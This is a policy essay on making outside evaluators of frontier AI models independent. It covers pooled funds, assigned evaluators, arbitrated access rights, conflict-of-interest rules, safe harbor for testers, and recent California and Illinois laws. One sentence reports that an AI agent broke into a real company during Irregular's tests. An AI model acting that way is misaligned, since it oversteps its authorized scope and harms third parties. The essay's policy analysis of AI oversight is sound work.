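With a pooled fund, developers pay into one account and somebody else uses the money to hire evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed one in 2025, to be run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, to start the fund, so a developer that disliked the evaluators' results could presumably stop paying.

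Kalkar and colleagues want a law that requires companies to pay into a fund. Companies would pay before anyone knew the results, and each company's fee would reflect how much work its models were likely to require. A public body would approve the budget. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and companies could not veto spending from it. Another part would pay for training, shared methods and grants to new evaluators.

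Other industries already have compulsory fees like this. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, shows the weakness of a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, but the board needs more money from Meta to continue.

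A simple levy on revenue would also raise plenty of money. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. A 0.1% levy on $65 billion would raise $65 million a year, nearly eight times the $8.2 million METR spent in 2024 and a little less than donors promised METR in six months of 2026. The revenue figure is unaudited and projects a shorter period over a whole year, so actual revenue could be quite different. But even at half that revenue, a levy on Anthropic alone would raise almost four times what METR spent in 2024.

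A compulsory fund would help most with evaluators that charge fees, such as Apollo Research and Faculty. It would do much less for METR, which already refuses fees, and it would not give any evaluator access to a model. Evaluators would also come to depend on the fund. If politicians controlled it, they could withhold money from an evaluator whose findings they disliked, which is one reason to govern it independently of them.

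### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

A fund changes little if each developer can still pick its own evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The fund's administrator would first check bidders' skills, staffing and security, then compare prices only among those that passed. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not ask for a more lenient one.

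The fund would pay evaluators in stages, for example when they finished collecting data and when they submitted their report. The fund's administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward favorable ones. Evaluators would not earn more for finding more faults either, since that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

If evaluators were assigned to developers, as auditors were assigned to plants in the Gujarat experiment, a developer couldn't drop an evaluator over an embarrassing report. This would help METR more than the funding would.

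Assigning evaluators works well only when the administrator has several good candidates. If only SecureBio and one other organization had adequate biology tests, a developer could easily guess which one would be assigned, and the administrator would have trouble replacing either after poor work.

### A legal right of access

An assigned evaluator still can't do much if the developer shows it very little. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for settling disputes over access:

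1. The evaluator writes down what it needs to see, why and for how long.
2. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. The company complies or proposes an alternative.
4. If they can't agree, an impartial arbitrator makes a final, binding decision.
5. The evaluator reports what it still could not see, and it can conclude that the evidence was insufficient.

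The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a similar procedure. Researchers who want a platform's data must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can suggest other data instead.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the internal model behind most of the agents or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for these limits, but nobody outside the company could overrule it. An arbitrator could have examined those reasons and perhaps let two researchers run the model on OpenAI's own machines.

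Letting evaluators report insufficient evidence matters because a developer could otherwise pass by hiding information. Apollo can already list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI. If evaluators had a legal right to answers, an arbitrator could order OpenAI to provide them, and a regulator could reject an incomplete report.

Arbitration may be too slow for pre-release tests. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, and a dispute could easily last longer. The developer would gain by stalling if it could release the model during the dispute, but if it had to wait, an evaluator could delay the release with an unreasonable request. A law would need short deadlines for both sides, and probably a standard package of access that nobody has to argue about.

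A legal right of access is the most direct remedy for evaluators' dependence on developers for access. It could also bring in more evaluators, because newcomers would not need to spend years building good relations with a developer. Developers would still have a fair claim to keep their secrets protected. Kalkar and colleagues would require security checks on evaluators, and evaluators that mishandled confidential information could lose their official status.

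### Limits on shares, clients and job moves

Some conflicts of interest would remain even with a fund and a right of access. The AEF-1 standard bars people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company. Kalkar and colleagues support this rule and would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The second rule would be a problem for Goodfire, which is supposed to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, and might be one for Faculty, whose owner does business with Anthropic.

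Accountants' international ethics code also requires extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. A strict 15% cap would be too low for AI evaluators. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven clients to comply, and it might not find seven developers willing to pay. A cap could start much higher and fall as the field grew.

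*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms for audits, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor that accepts easier ones. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch AI, so some evaluators helped propose rules that would bind them.

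In such a small field, waiting periods can exclude experienced people who are hard to replace. The project Beth Barnes founded tested GPT-4 less than a year after she left OpenAI, so a 12-month rule would have kept her off one of the first tests of this kind. Rotating whole organizations would also waste experience, but changing only the lead evaluator every few years, as audit firms do with partners, would preserve most of it.

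### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but developers' terms often forbid attempts to get past its safeguards. A researcher who tries can lose their account or face a lawsuit. A "safe harbor" is a promise, in law or in a contract, not to punish people who run these tests in good faith.

Researchers have for years wanted legal protection for outside evaluators. Many speakers called for it at an October 2024 workshop described on the Princeton technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that people who test ordinary software have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but AI researchers do not. He had attacked AI models himself and found it unclear whom to notify when a flaw in a developer's model also affected other companies' products.

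*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting only those who follow established good practice, and ensuring that victims can still hold someone responsible. The second condition matters because a safe harbor shouldn't excuse a tester whose AI agent breaks into a real company, as happened during Irregular's tests.

This reform would increase the number of evaluators at low cost, since universities and small groups could use it without asking a developer. But it would not give them funding or access to unreleased models.

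### More testers on the public payroll

Governments could also do more of the testing themselves. UK AISI runs on public money, so a developer can't threaten its income, but it still needs developers' agreement to get unreleased models. The European AI Office has legal power to evaluate models, but its safety unit is small and it buys much of its expertise from outside.

Hiring enough specialists would probably mean paying them more than normal public salaries. Kalkar and colleagues worry about salary caps and political interference even at the body that would approve evaluators, and suggest it may be better to keep that body outside government. They don't want the body to run tests itself, because that would create a conflict of interest.

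A larger government team would also recruit from the same small pool as METR and the developers. A modest team could still do a lot of good by repeating a random sample of outside evaluators' tests, which needs fewer people than testing everything.

| Reform | Dependence on money | Dependence on access | Size of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund | Much lower for evaluators that charge fees | Unchanged | Larger, if newcomers get grants |
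| Assignment by a third body | Lower | Lower, because a developer can't drop a critic | Little direct effect |
| Right of access with arbitration | Unchanged | Much lower | Larger, if newcomers share the right |
| Limits on shares and clients | Lower | Unchanged | Possibly smaller |
| Waiting periods and rotation | Slightly lower | Unchanged | Smaller at first |
| Safe harbor | Unchanged | Lower for released models only | Larger |
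| More government testers | Public money replaces fees | Lower only with legal powers | Larger, but with more competition for staff |

The best combination is probably assignment and a right of access, paid for by a compulsory fund. None of the laws passed so far includes all three.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026, creates an official status for evaluators. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency can designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or give IVOs any right of access.

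CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that under earlier drafts, if a certified model harmed someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this, because a developer that could gain legal protection through certification and choose its own evaluator would have looked for a lenient one. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

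A companion law, AB 1405, sets stricter rules on independence. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the work being audited. Their reports must describe any serious gaps in access. Apollo once advised a developer on the part of its safety policy about deceptive models. AB 1405 would bar Apollo from auditing that part if Apollo had largely designed it.

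The rules on job moves are weaker than in an early draft, which barred auditors from joining the company within 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company can apply the day after it ends. The law also covers only audits of compliance with state law, which may leave out much of what METR and Apollo now do.

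Illinois made audits compulsory with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From 2028, developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, its conflicts of interest and the publication of its report. The law also sets requirements for access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

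Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must be "financially independent" of the developers, which is hard to reconcile with the developer hiring the auditor. They also found nothing in the law that gives a public body the job of deciding who qualifies as an auditor.

Lawyers also describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework, so a company could get a clean audit by following a weak one.

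Each violation of the Illinois law can cost up to $3 million, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 25 minutes. A bad audit might hurt the company more than the penalty by alarming customers and investors.

Connecticut approved a voluntary pilot in May 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards, and companies whose systems pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. If companies can also choose which IVO assesses them, some will probably look for the easiest one.

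The FRONTIER AI Act, which had been introduced in Congress but not passed as of October 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate federal draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. Small nonprofits might need protection like that to take part, but it would leave people harmed by a careless evaluation with little recourse.

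The EU's code of practice has the clearest terms on access. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, with some exceptions. They also promise outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against good-faith testing or publication, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But signing is voluntary, and developers still choose the evaluators.

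| Law or code | Status | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? | Main rule on independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026, criteria due by 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency | No payment based on results | No right of access |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026, registration from 2029 | No | Auditors register with the same agency | No auditing one's own work | Auditors must report gaps |
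| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | No designated body | Conflict-of-interest screening | Some requirements |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot passed in May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | | |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce | | |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developers, within the code's criteria | Evaluators must be independent | Free access after release |

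The Connecticut and federal entries show the position in October 2026. An empty cell doesn't mean that the text has no rule.

### Demand before supply

A law can require an audit before enough people know how to do one. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist." Business groups had similarly called California's AB 1405 premature because there were not yet comprehensive standards or qualified auditors, according to a California Legislature analysis of the 2025 draft. Legislators later moved the bill's start from 2027 to 2029.

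The number of people needed depends heavily on what the law requires. Suppose eight developers need audits, and each audit takes six people four months. That comes to 192 person-months, or 16 people working full time for a year. Auditing each developer twice a year would take 32 people. Permanent embedded teams of six at all eight developers would take 48, about as many as METR's whole staff. If these invented numbers are roughly right, the field could cope with the Illinois audits by 2028 but would struggle to embed evaluators at every developer.

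Big accounting firms could also do yearly compliance audits with some technical help, but they might do them superficially. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against letting audits become a "checkbox exercise", and an auditor who confirms that a company held the right meetings may learn nothing about whether the company's model hides misbehavior.

Under the EU's code, a developer that makes a reasonable effort but can't find a qualified evaluator doesn't have to use one. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also means that developers can benefit when the field stays small.

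Licensing could make the shortage worse by protecting the evaluators that already have work. California will look for demonstrated expertise, and METR, Apollo and SecureBio can point to years of tests on unreleased models. Newcomers can't get that experience until a developer invites them to test one. AB 1405 also gives licensed accountants an easier route, because they can satisfy the law's rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional rules. That may bring in large firms, but it doesn't help small groups with good new tests.

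Credit ratings offer a warning, since three agencies still dominated the market decades after American regulators began giving agencies official recognition.

Licensing could be designed so that it doesn't shut out small or new evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators for particular kinds of work, so a small group could qualify in biology without expertise in hacking. Groups could also apply together, with one responsible for the result. Smaller evaluators would have less paperwork, and grants from the pooled fund would help new groups train staff and develop methods.

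Proficiency tests would help even more. Forensic laboratories take them to show that their staff can analyze samples correctly, sometimes without knowing which samples are tests. An examiner could test AI evaluators in a similar way by planting a fault in a model and seeing which applicants find it. A new evaluator could then prove its skill without an invitation from a developer, and a well-known one that missed the fault would have to explain why.

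A more open field would need better policing, since some of the new evaluators would do poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar body to inspect a random selection of evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that draw credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

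Access rights, grants and proficiency tests can start now, and they would increase the supply of evaluators before the Illinois mandate takes effect. If a strict licensing system came first, the licenses would mostly go to the small group of existing evaluators.

### Whose risks would the evaluators check?

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these laws focus on a few developers and on catastrophes. They cite a bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, which would let the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants or gives children bad lessons could harm many people without coming close to that threshold. By focusing on catastrophes, the government would also adopt the developers' view of which dangers matter.

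The companies that use AI often can't investigate these everyday harms because the developer has the information they need. When Michigan's state auditor examined software that the unemployment agency used, the agency had to ask an outside company for the data and didn't give the auditor complete data on time. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make developers share information with evaluators who test a finished product in a school or an office, as well as with those who test the model.

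There is still good reason to start with catastrophic risks. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is most useful before release and requires unusual access, and very few people are qualified to do it. Hiring tools are already on the market, so universities and regulators can study how they treat applicants, and discrimination laws already apply to them. If METR's staff spent their time on hiring tools, nobody could easily take over their work on loss of control.

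That argument supports having the scarcest evaluators work on the most severe risks, but not excluding everyday harms from the law. California's SB 813 covers AI systems in general, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes addiction and self-harm among the risks that auditors of the leading developers should check. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the question, since two of them organize a project that tests AI in real-world use and could benefit if more money went to such testing.

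A compulsory fund could pay for testing models for deception and for evaluating products such as AI tutors from separate budgets, with different evaluators. Someone who knows how schools work is better placed to judge an AI tutor than a specialist in deceptive models, and hiring that person would not take staff away from METR.
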